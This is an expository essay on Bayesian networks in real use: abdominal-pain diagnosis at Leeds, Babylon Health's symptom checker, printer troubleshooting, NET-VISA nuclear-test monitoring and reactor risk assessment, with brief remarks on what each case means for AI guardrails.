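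Changing the model usually means retraining the inference network. Ko and Domke (2026) avoid this in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* by giving a single network a description of the model along with the data. Sampling can then improve the network's answers. Such corrections matter because errors in a learned step can bias the result however long the program runs, as *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) warns about its own method.

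### A check before every action

Computing only the probability of harm, as a guardrail would, can be as hard as computing the probabilities of all 534 diseases if many observations share many possible causes. With Quickscore, the check would be fast when nearly all observations are normal and slowest when many are abnormal, which is when it matters most. The designer has to decide in advance what happens if the calculation doesn't finish in time. Blocking the action by default could harm a patient who urgently needs treatment.

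ACAS X avoided this problem by doing most of its computing before the flight, which was possible because its model had few variables. The designer of a larger model can restrict its structure so that exact inference always finishes before the deadline. But this limits what the model can express, just as using a noisy-OR prevents a model from representing drug interactions.

If the model is too complicated for exact inference, the guardrail can use a sound upper bound on the risk. But if the bounds are as wide as many of Jaakkola and Jordan's were, the guardrail will block a great many harmless actions. A quick estimate would let more of them through, but it could understate the risk of a dangerous action.

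Learned inference also brings back part of the problem that explicit models were meant to solve. A pharmacist could still read the hospital's model and correct the entry for two drugs, but the probability the guardrail acts on would come from a neural network's weights. Someone would have to retrain or test that network to make sure the correction had taken effect. The hospital could recalculate a sample of each day's decisions overnight with a slow, exact method, which would reveal frequent errors but probably not one that occurs once in a million decisions.

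## Bayesian diagnosis in clinics, from Leeds to Babylon Health

Researchers tested Pathfinder on microscope slides and QMR-DT on written cases. Years earlier, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds had tried a simpler Bayesian program on patients as they arrived in hospital. It dealt with acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began within the past week. Surgeons have to decide quickly whether to operate. If they wait too long, an inflamed appendix can burst, but if they operate too readily, some patients have unnecessary surgery.

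### 304 patients in Leeds

The program chose among seven diagnoses. About half the patients had one of these, "non-specific abdominal pain", which means that doctors found no particular cause. Like the simple version of Pathfinder, the program treated symptoms as independent once the diagnosis is known, so it needed only a prior for each diagnosis and a table of how often each symptom accompanies it.

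De Dombal's team took these numbers from patients' records. Other researchers preferred to ask doctors for estimates, which would have avoided the need for large surveys of patients. When the Leeds team tried using doctors' estimates, the program did significantly worse, as Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. The team also checked whether doctors agreed on each symptom and sign. They dropped the items that doctors interpreted very differently and wrote exact definitions for the rest.

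In 1971 the team ran the program on 304 patients at Leeds General Infirmary, using what a mid-ranking doctor had recorded on first seeing each patient. They withheld the results from the doctors in charge and later compared the program's and the doctors' diagnoses with the final diagnosis, which often came from an operation. The program's most probable diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients. The most senior doctor on each case was right for 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program missed one of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors missed ten. It also mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis six times, while the doctors did so 27 times.

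Eight of the program's 25 failures were patients whose disease wasn't on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. This misspecification did little damage because fewer than 3% of patients on this ward had such a disease. In two other cases the doctors couldn't agree on what to enter, so the program gave no answer.

The team then extended the series to 552 patients and noticed that the doctors themselves were improving. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. The trial had helped patients, but the program's probabilities may not have been the reason.

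### Other hospitals, other patients

The largest British test followed in the 1980s, with eight hospitals, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports that the program now used records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Its top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, well below the 91.8% in Leeds. The figure rose to just over 70% when the researchers added cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. Part of the drop from Leeds probably came from less reliable information, since less experienced doctors were now examining the patients.

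Results in Scotland were worse. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56% to 62%. The doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. That seems too sweeping, because the original program's list of diseases left out gynaecological and urinary causes of pain, which is a fault in the list rather than in Bayes' rule.

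Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, used 32 studies to measure how a tool's performance depended on where it was tested. The tools included simple scores and neural networks as well as Bayesian programs. The measure of performance was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. This ratio was 8.2 times as high for tools tested on new patients at the hospital that had developed them as for tools tested elsewhere.

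A tool that detects 90% of appendicitis cases and clears 90% of other patients, for example, has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. Dividing that by 8.2 leaves about 10, the odds ratio of a tool that is right for only 76% of each group. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences, such as who ran the test, may explain part of the gap. Tools also had odds ratios about three times as high when their own developers evaluated them.

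A Bayesian program can lose accuracy in a new hospital even if the disease behaves in exactly the same way there. Hasman points out that the priors depend on which patients get referred. In the 1971 trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis. In a later British trial in an emergency department, only 6% did. Suppose a patient's findings are five times as probable with appendicitis as without it (an invented figure). Bayes' rule gives

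surgical ward: 0.28 × 5 / (0.28 × 5 + 0.72) ≈ 0.66

emergency department: 0.06 × 5 / (0.06 × 5 + 0.94) ≈ 0.24

A program that kept the ward's prior would give the emergency doctors a probability of 66% when the correct one is 24%. A guardrail with a fixed threshold would similarly block or allow the wrong actions if it were moved to a setting with different base rates.

Any hospital can easily correct this error in the prior by counting its own cases. Differences in language are harder to fix. Hasman reports that doctors in different places interpreted the program's terms differently, which changes the meaning of every entry in the symptom tables and could make the program dangerous. New hospitals therefore had to train their doctors before they could use it properly.

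A program can also go out of date even if it stays in the same place. In the 1950s, perforated ulcers were the second most common reason for surgery in these patients, but they have since become much rarer.

### How much the forms did

Although the program was less accurate in the eight-hospital study, the doctors did much better after it was introduced. The first doctor to see each patient was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.6%. The rate of unnecessary operations fell by almost half, and the share of inflamed appendices that burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

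Each hospital paid about £2,500 for the computer and £500 a year for maintenance, and some also employed a part-time assistant for about £3,000 a year. Adams and colleagues estimated direct savings of £210,000 over two years. The computer and staffing costs do not include the work of collecting the 6,000 records.

Besides the program, the hospitals introduced a structured form that prompted doctors to ask the relevant questions and commit to a diagnosis. Blank diagnoses, which the study counted as errors, fell from 14% of cases to 2%. Four of the hospitals gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, about half of the total gain, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. When doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

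Liu and colleagues criticise the study for pooling eight hospitals that had followed different designs. Comparing one period with another also can't rule out other changes as the cause of any difference. Liu and colleagues found only one randomised trial, in which Wellwood and colleagues divided 40 doctors into four groups. The doctors saw 5,193 patients.

| What the doctors received | Patients admitted | Appendicitis cases recognised by the first doctor |
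|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.8% | 28.4% |
| Forms | 38.2% | 42.4% |
| Forms and program | 38.5% | 47.9% |
| Forms, program and monthly feedback | 34.2% | 45.6% |

Forms and feedback each reduced admissions, but adding the program to the forms made no further difference. The program may have helped doctors recognise a few more cases of appendicitis, though each group had at most 102 such cases, too few to be sure. Rates of burst appendices and unnecessary operations didn't differ reliably between the groups.

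Doctors in the group with forms and the program had its answer before making their own diagnosis in only 39% of eligible cases, so the trial doesn't prove that the probabilities were useless. It tested the effect of providing the program in a hospital, rather than of doctors consulting it every time. In some hospitals, the rates of burst appendices and unnecessary operations also went back towards their old levels when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors still used the forms.

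Sutton's review of the field, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), attributes much of the benefit to the forms and some to the feedback, and recommends concentrating on both. A later study by de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (1991), partly supports this. It compared methods of support across 12,506 patients. Doctors who used forms and had trained with a computer teaching package did at least as well as doctors who used forms and got the computer's opinion on each patient. Doctors taught in advance also don't have to wait for an answer in an emergency.

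Liu and colleagues calculated that a paper checklist would probably be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer program, though the figure depends heavily on their assumptions.

### Five minutes a patient

In the eight-hospital study, the computer produced a diagnostic opinion in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers asked doctors to use it. Doctors typed in the details themselves in fewer than half of the cases, and project assistants often did it instead. Only about 5% of the users who answered a survey disapproved of the system on principle, but 30% said it took too long when they were busy. Hasman estimates that the desktop version took five minutes per patient, far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

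Use declined after the initial enthusiasm. Liu and colleagues report that at one hospital it fell from 64% of cases to 10%. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) studied seven health districts in north-west England that began using the system in 1987. A year later only two still used it routinely. Interviews pointed to weak support from senior doctors, negative attitudes among junior ones and a shortage of clerical help, rather than to faults in the probabilities.

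When the developers of another Bayesian program for abdominal pain moved it from a mainframe to a personal computer, the time per case fell from six minutes to two, and the share of cases in which doctors used it rose from 15% to 44%. Different doctors took part in the studies of the two versions, so the faster program may not explain the whole increase.

Doctors may also not consult a program because they are already sure of their diagnosis. Hasman describes a study of a computer system that advised on treating fractures, in which trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. Someone that confident is unlikely to spend five minutes on a second opinion. Hasman concludes that such programs will be widely used only when they are part of the system that already holds the patient's records, which would remove most of the typing. A guardrail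 that checks every action automatically doesn't depend on anyone choosing to consult it, but the people who oversee it may still be too confident to look at the reasons for its decisions.

### Babylon Health and the public

Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, offered a Bayesian network directly to patients. Users typed their symptoms into a chatbot, which asked further questions, listed possible causes and advised them whether to look after themselves, see a doctor or go to hospital. By October 2018 the company claimed 1.4 million users in Britain, including the health secretary, according to Forsdick (2018), in *Could an app replace your GP?*

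Medical experts drew the graph, which linked risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. Babylon took the priors from regional health statistics but relied on several doctors' estimates for the probabilities of symptoms, the kind of estimates that had made the Leeds program less accurate. A separate rule converted the probabilities into advice by weighing the harm each disease could do against the drawbacks of being too cautious.

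Babylon had tested an earlier symptom checker, called babylon check, with actors who played patients from 102 written cases, or vignettes. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* reports that the checker's advice was accurate in 90.2% of cases, compared with about 75% for doctors and nurses, and was never unsafe. The company's researchers acknowledged that the actors might have departed from their scripts when speaking to the doctors and nurses, which would make the human scores too low.

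In June 2018 Babylon announced that its new system could match doctors. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) gave the system and seven doctors the same 100 vignettes. The system listed the right condition in 80% of cases, and the doctors listed it in 84% on average. Independent judges rated the system's advice on what to do next as safe in 97% of cases, compared with 93% for the doctors. Ten of the study's thirteen authors worked for Babylon.

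Fraser, Coiera and Wong replied in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (*The Lancet*, 2018) that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do much worse. Doctors had entered the symptoms, although the product was meant for people without medical training. The researchers hadn't tested whether the differences were statistically significant. With only seven doctors, one who performed badly could lower their average enough to make the system look better by comparison. The judges also often disagreed about which diagnoses were appropriate.

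These are objections to the evidence, and they leave open whether the network was good. The objection about who enters the symptoms is probably the most serious, because the earlier programs depended so much on the person entering the findings. Pathfinder's users misread slides, and the Leeds team had to train doctors to use its terms. A frightened patient at home has had no such training and can't examine their own abdomen properly.

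Wong also warned in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* that companies can change such products very quickly, so a study of one version may not apply to the next. The article reports that people in several countries had used the symptom checker more than 1.7 million times.

### Asking which disease explains the symptoms

Babylon had used its network to rank diseases by their posterior probabilities, as the Leeds program and Pathfinder did. Its researchers then found a fault in this approach. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue that a doctor wants the disease that is causing the symptoms, which may not be the most probable one. They give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and tiredness. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among such patients but unlikely to explain these symptoms. Angina,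 pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

Take chest pain alone, with invented numbers. Half of these patients have emphysema, which in this simple model never causes chest pain. One in ten has angina, which causes it with probability 0.6, and anything else causes it with probability 0.1. The noisy-OR formula gives a patient with angina a 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 chance of chest pain, so

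P(angina | pain) = 0.1 × 0.64 / (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.42

The pain has no bearing on emphysema, which stays at 0.50 and comes first in the ranking.

Richens and colleagues instead ask how likely it is that the pain would be absent if the patient didn't have the disease. This is called a *counterfactual*, because it concerns something that didn't happen. For angina, the patient has to have the disease, the disease has to have produced the pain, and nothing else may have done so:

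0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.35

The probability is zero for emphysema, so angina now comes first. When a patient has several symptoms, the method adds the probabilities to get the expected number of symptoms that a cure would remove. A second version counts the symptoms that would remain if every other possible cause were absent.

Pearl's do operator predicts how an intervention would affect patients in general, but a counterfactual requires more. It estimates what would have happened under the intervention to a particular patient whose pain has already occurred. That estimate depends on the noisy-OR's assumption that each cause acts separately. Records of patients' diseases and symptoms can't fully confirm this assumption, because different mechanisms can produce the same probability tables.

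The researchers tested both rankings on 1,671 vignettes and compared them with 44 doctors, each of whom diagnosed at least 50 of the vignettes. The doctors were right 71.4% of the time on average, the ordinary ranking 72.5% and the counterfactual one 77.3%. The ordinary ranking would have placed in the top 48% of the doctors and the counterfactual one in the top 25%. The counterfactual ranking improved accuracy most for rare diseases.

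Both rankings used the same network with the same numbers, so the improvement came entirely from changing the question. This is good evidence that a causal model can be more useful than a purely statistical one, but weaker evidence about real patients, because whoever wrote the vignette had already decided which symptoms to mention and how to describe them. All three researchers worked at Babylon, which at first kept the data private, partly because the data included proprietary models. The *Author Correction* by Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) says the data supporting the findings are now public.

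Symptom checkers in general have scored much lower. Olsen's *Study* describes a review of ten studies, covering 48 symptom checkers, in which the right diagnosis came first in only 19% to 38% of cases. Half of the studies used real patients. The figures aren't directly comparable with Babylon's because the checkers, cases and scoring differed.

### Complaints, regulators and bankruptcy

In 2017, David Watkins, a cancer specialist who at first posted anonymously, began publishing recordings in which Babylon's chatbot seemed to miss signs of serious illness. In a widely reported comparison from 2019, the chatbot suggested a panic attack as the cause of sudden chest pain and nausea in a 59-year-old female smoker, but warned of a possible heart problem when the patient was a man of the same age with the same smoking habit and symptoms.

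Heart attacks are less common in women of that age, so a Bayesian network can correctly give the two patients different probabilities. The advice should also reflect how dangerous it is to miss a heart attack. The fault could have been in a prior, in the symptom tables or in the rule that turned probabilities into advice. Babylon's staff could inspect each of these, but Watkins could only try cases and check the answers, as he would with a neural network.

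In 2020 Babylon said that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and raised fewer than 100 concerns, of which 20 were genuine errors. Watkins said the number of tests was much lower. Because Watkins, a critic, designed the tests to find failures, they can't be used to estimate an error rate for ordinary users, but they did reveal failures that the company's own studies had not.

Regulation was weak. Forsdick described the app in 2018 as unregulated except by the company. British rules allowed makers of medical devices in the lowest risk class to certify their own products, and Babylon had put its chatbot in that class. The Care Quality Commission inspected the company's medical services but had no power over the chatbot. In December 2020 the MHRA, which regulates medical devices, wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns. An article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, *Will online symptom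 checkers improve health care in Australia?*, calls for formal approval of each checker, followed by continuing and open monitoring of what happens to users. A product that changes every few weeks would need such monitoring even after approval.

Babylon went public in New York in 2021 at a value of about $4.2 billion. By then most of its income came from American contracts that paid it a fixed sum to cover patients' care, so it lost money whenever the care cost more. In 2022 it lost more than $200 million. A rescue deal failed in August 2023, the American business went bankrupt, and administrators sold the British one to eMed. These losses, like the earlier valuation, are poor evidence about the Bayesian network. None of Babylon's three studies followed real patients to see what happened to them, so it remains unknown whether the chatbot made people safer.

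### From accurate networks to useful ones

Babylon was unusual in getting a medical Bayesian network into wide use. *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2021) found 3,810 articles and kept 123, after excluding those that were about other methods or treated Bayesian networks as one algorithm among several. Most developers had improvised the way they built their networks and described the process too poorly for others to repeat it. The review also found little adoption in practice and a gap between an accurate network and a useful one.

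A companion review by Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), *Bayesian networks in healthcare: What is preventing their adoption?*, examined 116 of the articles for obstacles to clinical use. The reviewers found no widespread use of the networks in clinics, and found that developers rarely discussed what might stop doctors from using them. Developers who did name an obstacle generally hadn't linked it to a possible solution.

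## Bayesian models in industry: fault diagnosis, nuclear-test monitoring and reactor risk

Babylon's studies never followed real patients, so errors in its network could go unnoticed. In industry, users of probabilistic models discover errors at very different speeds. A printer repair works or fails within minutes. Seismologists who watch for nuclear tests check a computer's list of events within days. The operator of a nuclear reactor may never find out whether the estimated risk of a meltdown was right.

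### Ranking repairs by probability and cost

*Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) uses Bayesian networks to plan repairs with the lowest expected cost. The program can recommend a repair before it has identified the fault, because the job is over as soon as a repair works. Suppose a printer won't print and exactly one of three things is wrong (the numbers are invented).

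| Repair | Probability that it works | Minutes | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in the cable | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Clear a paper jam | 0.3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Reinstall the driver | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

The best order follows the last column, probability divided by cost. The user always spends a minute on the cable, goes on to the paper jam only if the cable wasn't the fault, and so on. The expected time is

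1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.4 minutes

Starting with the most probable fault and working down would take 11.7 minutes. To see why the rule works, compare doing repair A just before repair B with the reverse. For the first two steps, A should come first if

C_A + (1 − p_A) × C_B < C_B + (1 − p_B) × C_A

which simplifies to p_A / C_A > p_B / C_B. The same comparison holds for any two neighbouring steps, so any other order can be improved by swapping.

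The proof assumes that there is a single fault, that costs don't depend on the order of the steps, and that the only observation is whether the machine now works. Without these assumptions the problem grows very quickly. With five parts and three possible observations, the full tree of plans has nearly 340,000 endpoints. The program therefore looks only one observation ahead. It compares the cost of starting repairs now with the cost of making one observation first, takes the cheaper option and recalculates. It calls a technician when doing so has a better ratio than any remaining repair.

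Heckerman and colleagues tested the planner on 1,000 simulated cars that wouldn't start. Diagnosis and repair cost an average of $154 per car with the planner, $298 with a fixed routine that began with the cheapest checks, and $457 with random repairs. Somebody who knew the fault in advance would have spent $127. But the researchers generated the faults from the same Bayesian network that the planner used, so the test shows that the shortcuts add little expense when the model is right, and provides no evidence about how well the model describes real cars.

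A repair can also make earlier observations out of date. Suppose a car's fuel gauge reads empty. One tank in ten is empty, and 3% of gauges are stuck on empty (again, invented figures). How likely is the gauge to move after the driver fills the tank? The old reading no longer describes the tank, but it is still evidence that the gauge may be stuck:

P(gauge works | reads empty) = 0.97 × 0.1 / (0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03) ≈ 0.76

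A program that discarded the old reading would answer 97%. Heckerman and colleagues avoid this by making two copies of every variable that the action can change, one for before the action and one for after. Both copies of the gauge reading depend on a single variable for the gauge's condition, which filling the tank doesn't affect. A guardrail for an AI agent would need something similar, because the agent's actions keep changing things it has already observed.

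Breese and Heckerman (2013, first presented in 1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, used the two copies to plan experiments. When a computer can't print over a network, their program suggests printing locally to see whether the fault lies in the computer. In their example, this lowers the expected repair time from 13.62 minutes to 12.98, including two minutes to change the settings and restore them. Microsoft delivered a simpler version, without the experiments, in a support kit for Windows 95.

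### Hewlett-Packard's printer models

Most people who repair printers don't understand Bayesian networks as Breese and Heckerman did. In the late 1990s Hewlett-Packard and Aalborg University in Denmark started a project called SACSO to let printer experts build the networks themselves. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Bayesian-Network Troubleshooters* (Skaanning 2013, first presented in 2000) describes the software they used.

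The expert starts with one complaint, such as print that is too light, and lists its causes in a tree. A toner cartridge fault, for example, divides into a defective cartridge and an empty one. The expert then estimates how probable each cause is given that its parent in the tree is present. In Skaanning's example, the toner cartridge accounts for 17.9% of light print, settings in the application for 23.1% and "other problem" for 5.1%. This is easier than judging how often cartridges fail in general, because the expert compares only a few causes at a time and the figures must add up to 100%.

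For each repair, the expert estimates how likely the repair is to fix each cause if done properly, and how likely the user is to do it properly. The cost of a repair combines time, money, the risk of breaking something else, and insult, since experienced users may resent being asked whether the printer is on.

The software builds the network in the background. While matching repairs to causes, experts often found a cause that no repair would fix, or a repair that fixed none of the listed causes, and went back to add what was missing. This check catches an omission only if it leaves a cause or repair unmatched, so it would miss a cause that the expert forgot along with its repair.

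The six or seven experts on the project learned to use the tool in a few days. One of them built and validated the 70 to 80 networks for a printer in a month, or roughly two hours each. By 2000 the team had about 200 networks for four printers. They built only 30 to 40 of these from scratch and assembled the others from existing pieces. When somebody corrected the shared entry for the toner cartridge, the tool updated every network that used it. This made maintenance much less error-prone than editing each table by hand, as Nathwani and Heckerman had done with Pathfinder.

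The networks were cheap partly because they were simple. They assumed a single fault and treated observations as independent once the cause is known. They also relied on the user to choose the right complaint, and users had trouble telling spots, bands and stripes apart, so Skaanning's team combined these complaints in one larger network. Bigger machines are harder to model, and Troiano and De Pasquale found that they couldn't apply Bayesian networks directly to an industrial plant and had to divide the system into parts.

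Hewlett-Packard spun off the research unit in 2001 as a company called Dezide. Skaanning (2004), in *First Commercial Bayesian Software for Intelligent Troubleshooting and Diagnostics*, names Denmark's largest telephone company among Dezide's early customers. Ottosen (2012), in *Solutions and Heuristics for Troubleshooting with Dependent Actions and Conditional Costs*, describes a later troubleshooter for Hewlett-Packard's customers. The troubleshooter starts when the printer sends an error code, and it reports successful repairs to a central server. The server uses these reports to adjust the model, then sends the new version to users' computers.

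Around 2008 Dezide announced a sale to a large computer company that hoped to cut calls about common problems by at least 10%. Dezide's undated *EFFICIENT troubleshooting* describes a platform based on Bayesian networks for technicians who repair equipment on site. The approach has therefore survived commercially, though a count of successful repairs would be stronger evidence that it works.

### Finding explosions among earthquakes

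The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions and has 187 signatories (CTBTO, 2025). It isn't in force yet, but the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing to enforce it, already runs a worldwide network of sensors and a data centre.

According to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), the sensor data are hard to interpret because about 120 seismic stations report many thousands of detections a day, and as many as 90% are false. The data centre's older program, Global Association, groups detections that could have come from the same event. It misses nearly a third of the events in the range of sizes that matters, and about half of the events it reports are spurious. A large team of analysts then corrects its list.

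Arora, Russell (later a proponent of Guaranteed Safe AI) and colleagues replaced the grouping rules with a *generative* model that could simulate a day of data. The model first draws seismic events at random, averaging 4.6 an hour, and gives each one a time, place, depth and magnitude. For every event and station, it then draws which of 14 types of wave the station detects, when they arrive and how strong they are. Finally, it adds false detections caused by noise and by the vibrations that trail a wave.

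To interpret real data, NET-VISA uses Bayes' rule to search for the most probable set of events given the detections. It proposes events that could explain the detections, adjusts their positions, moves detections from one event to another, and drops an event if the data are more probable without it.

For example, suppose (with invented figures) that the odds of an event at a certain place and time start at 1 to 1,000. Three stations each have a detection that is 50 times as probable if the event happened as if it didn't, which raises the odds to 50³ / 1,000, or 125 to 1. Two other stations would each detect such an event 95% of the time, but they registered nothing. Each missing detection multiplies the odds by about 0.05, so the odds fall to about 0.3 to 1, and the program drops the event. Older methods typically ignore stations that detected nothing.

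A country might test a bomb in a place that never has earthquakes. The model therefore bases 99.9% of its location prior on past events and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over the globe. An explosion far from any past event starts with odds about 1,000 times lower than under a uniform prior. In the example, two more matching detections would make up for this, since together they raise the odds by a factor of 50², or 2,500. If the prior were zero, like some of Nathwani's probabilities in Pathfinder, no number of detections would be enough.

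### How many events NET-VISA misses

Arora and colleagues compared the two programs on seven days of data held out from training. NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than Global Association and reported no more false events. If Global Association misses a third of events, NET-VISA would miss about one in eight.

These figures use the analysts' final list as the truth, but the analysts start from the older program's output. Bondár, Arora and Le Bras note in a poster, also titled *NET-VISA*, that this biases the list towards that program. In *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019) report a comparison with 292 reference events from 2013, which the International Seismological Centre had listed as ground truth.

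| | Events found | Events missed | Average location error for 93 events found by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Association | 99 | 193 (66%) | 75 km |
| NET-VISA | 135 | 157 (54%) | 90 km |
| Analysts | 126 | 166 (57%) | 19 km |

By this measure, NET-VISA missed 19% fewer events than the older program, a much smaller improvement than 60%. It found slightly more events than the analysts but located them far less accurately. No analyst or program found 144 of the events, probably because many were too small for the CTBTO's network to register clearly.

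Work on NET-VISA began in 2009. The CTBTO started running it alongside Global Association in July 2017, and since January 2018 analysts have used it to look for events that the older program missed. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared the 1,200 days after this change with two earlier periods of the same length. The analysts' list grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day. Ali and colleagues recommended making NET-VISA the main program and Global Association the supplement.

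Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) were still testing the latest version of NET-VISA in a copy of the full operational set-up. The CTBTO does not appear to have announced the switch to NET-VISA since then, so the system probably still had a supporting role in late 2026, seventeen years after the project started.

NET-VISA is easy to oversee in that role because it lists the detections that each proposed event would explain, and an analyst can look at the original signals and reject the event. The analysts' corrections also go back into the model, which recalculates many of its probabilities every week from the latest 60 days of the analysts' event list. However, the model can't learn from an event that both the program and the analysts miss, because that event never enters the list.

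Nearly all this feedback concerns earthquakes. North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 provide very little data on explosions. Waves from an explosion travel through the same rock, so much of what the model learns from earthquakes should apply to explosions too, but a country trying to hide a test would choose conditions where it doesn't. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a successor, SIGVISA, that models the raw signals instead of a list of detections. Signals from five events at North Korea's test site had very similar shapes, which should help SIGVISA recognise another test there but would help less with the first test at a new site.

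### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers have even less data on core damage, the event they care about most. They estimate its frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, which uses two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Every path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core. A *fault tree* shows how one of these systems could fail, tracing the failure back through AND and OR gates to single parts, such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates engineers can measure.

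Suppose a reactor loses grid power 0.03 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails to do so with probability 0.02. If both fail, a battery-powered cooling system takes over, which fails with probability 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and a real assessment has thousands of parts.) If all these failures are independent, the core damage frequency is

0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0000006 per year

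or less than one in a million.

A fault tree translates directly into a Bayesian network. Each part becomes a variable without parents, and its failure probability becomes the prior. Each gate becomes a variable whose table contains only zeros and ones. An AND gate, for instance, fails with probability 1 if all its parents have failed and with probability 0 otherwise. The disturbance and the safety systems from the event tree are the parents of a final variable for core damage.

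The network can also represent a *common cause*, something that disables several parts together, as one more variable with an arrow to each of them. Say that 5% of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, that stops both. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.019 × 0.019 ≈ 0.00136

instead of 0.0004, so the core damage frequency is more than three times as high, at about two in a million. The network also works backwards. If both generators fail, the probability that they had a common cause is 0.001 / 0.00136, or about 73%, so an engineer should check the fuel before stripping down the engines.

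Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off the grid and destroys the generators and batteries. This event adds 0.001 to the core damage frequency, about 500 times as much as everything else in the model. An assessment that leaves out the flood could be wrong by a factor of about 500, even with perfect data on every pump and valve.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the equipment for distributing power, and three reactors melted down.

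*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the predicted number of core damage events with the actual number. The world's reactors had run for about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Over that time, about one event would be expected at a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which the paper describes as the most conservative figure for the usual type of reactor. There had been three, counting Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, or five if Fukushima's three reactors are counted separately.

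This is weaker evidence against the predictions than it looks. If accidents are independent and the true average number is between 1 and 1.5, the chance of three or more is between 8% and 19%. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately raises the total to five, and the chance of five or more is below 2%. But that calculation treats their failures as independent, when one tsunami caused all three. Lower predictions fit the record much less well. Some plants have a calculated frequency of one in 100,000 per year. If that were the average for all reactors, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about one in 2,000.

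The paper also concludes that accidents causing more than a billion dollars of damage are about 100 times as frequent as the industry estimates.

### The argument over omitted events

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the calculated frequency is biased downwards because the calculation can't account for dependence between a disturbance and the systems meant to protect against it. At Fukushima, the tsunami was both a disturbance and the reason the protection failed. A Bayesian network can represent such a link, as the flood variable did, but only once somebody has thought of it, so the criticism applies most strongly to links that nobody has listed. Wortman and colleagues add that no direct observations can show how prone a particular plant is to core damage.

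Engineers who defend risk assessment reply that Fukushima exposed a poor assessment of the tsunami hazard, not a fault in event trees and fault trees. Japanese operators had concentrated on failures inside their plants. An assessment that included large tsunamis would have shown that one wave could disable generators in low-lying rooms, and moving some of them uphill would have cost little compared with the accident. This reply is a convincing defence of the method, but it gives less reason to trust any particular result, because a reader can't tell from a low core damage frequency whether the plant is safe or the assessment left out a hazard such as a large tsunami.

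Defenders also object to using the accident record as a test. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no counterpart in most countries, and its crew had switched off safety systems for an experiment. Without it, the record contains two accidents, or four if each Fukushima reactor counts, and two would be consistent with a frequency of one in 10,000. Operators also change their plants after each accident, so each new accident happens at a plant somewhat different from the last one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, gives an early example, in which designers adopted the rule that a reactor's physics should always counteract a rise in power after engineers lost control of an experimental reactor in Idaho.

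This makes past accidents a poor guide to today's reactors, but it doesn't make the calculated figures more reliable. According to the same study, some nuclear experts think each reactor is so unusual that nobody can assign a risk to it. The study also cites a chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators who said the industry is overconfident in evaluating risk.

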